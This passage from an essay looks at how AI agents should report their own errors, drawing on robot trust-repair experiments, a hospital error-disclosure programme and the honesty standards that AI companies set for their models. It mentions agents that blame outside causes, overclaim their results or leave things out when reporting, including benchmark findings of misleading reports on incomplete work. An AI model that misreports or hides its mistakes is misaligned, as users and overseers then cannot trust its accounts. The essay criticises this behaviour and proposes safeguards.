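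Denial did worse in an experiment described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof. Can we trust them again?* (2021), in which 164 people checked a robot's work as it loaded boxes. Participants credited the robot with more integrity and goodwill after an apology than after a denial, and explanations improved its perceived integrity the most. Because they were checking the robot's work, they may have been able to see that the denial was false, whereas people in the delivery game had little way to check the robot's excuse. A denial may protect trust only until the user looks at the evidence, as Jamei's questions to Instinct suggest.

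The cause a robot gives for its error also affects how well it regains trust. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had 82 people play a competitive game against a robot that broke a promise, and varied whether the robot framed this as a failure of competence or integrity and whether it apologised or denied it. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), an apology can help when people put the error down to a lack of competence. The paper also describes a navigation experiment in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best and admitting a problem of integrity repaired it least. Training an agent on users' trust ratings could therefore teach it to blame the website for its own mistakes, an incentive that developers can avoid by rewarding accurate reports instead.

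Good wording can't make up for repeated failures. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that after three violations, no strategy fully restored people's view of a robot's ability or integrity. According to research summarised in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler repairs, so an agent should promise that an error won't recur only if someone has changed the program to prevent it. Sen and Lee cite an experiment in which showing that a system had improved raised trust above its starting level.

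There is less evidence about silence. *WSM-Aware HRI* notes that denial did worse than no repair in some conditions, and an apology from a robot that fetched the wrong item made no significant difference compared with silence. In these cases, people already knew about the mistake, but makers need a comparison between users who hear of a hidden mistake from the agent and users who discover it later themselves.

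### Legal exposure and the example of hospitals

A company's lawyers may object that "I paid the wrong person £400" is an admission that a customer could use in court. Silence gives the company limited protection, because the payment and the agent's log exist anyway. Not telling the user can also hurt them, because they may have to report an error to the bank quickly. Under Wells Fargo's new terms, for example, customers remain liable until they tell the bank they have revoked an agent's authority.

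The agent can report the facts without deciding who is legally responsible. It can say "I sent £400 to the wrong account at 11:05", which gives the user what they need, but it has no basis for a legal conclusion such as "my maker is liable for your loss". It should also let the user decide what to tell other people, because an apology to the recipient of a mistaken payment, for example, could affect the user's own legal position.

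Hospitals have faced the same objection for much longer. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began to investigate medical errors, tell patients about them and offer compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared its records from before and after the change:

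| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time from claim to resolution | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Average monthly liability costs also fell by about 59%. These results contradict the prediction that openness must lead to many more lawsuits. They don't prove that disclosure caused the improvement, because the study had no control group and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during part of the period.

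Besides admitting mistakes, the programme's staff also investigated each case before explaining it, and the hospital could offer money. An agent that discloses an error within seconds does so before anyone has investigated, and it can't compensate anyone unless its maker has set up a way to do so. Michigan's hospitals also employed their doctors and insured themselves, so one organisation could decide to disclose and pay. After a personal agent's mistake, the maker, the shop and the bank may blame one another. The closest equivalent would be a maker that has its own staff investigate serious disclosures and refunds losses that its agent caused.

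### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists standards of good professional work for Claude. One is "being honest about what you did and didn't do", about how confident it is in its conclusions, and about any mistakes it made. This covers omissions as well as false claims, so an agent that took a code from an inbox would have to mention it.

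Anthropic also wants Claude to take ownership of its mistakes "without excessive anxiety, self-flagellation, or scrupulosity". An agent that followed this advice would have included the Antigravity agent's sentence about the drive but left out its declarations of horror.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models not to mislead users through false statements or by "withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". The word "materially" means that an agent must disclose a second payment but can leave out a corrected misclick, which changes nothing the user believes about the task. Instinct's claim about a saved session would have broken this rule if the model had made it knowingly.

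Current models often fall short of what the companies ask for in these documents. In OverclaimBench, every Claude and GPT model gave a misleading report in more than half of the reviews it left incomplete. A maker that builds a personal agent on one of these models therefore can't rely on the model to report its mistakes unprompted. The program that runs the model has to check the log against the user's permissions and notify the user when a logged action goes beyond them.
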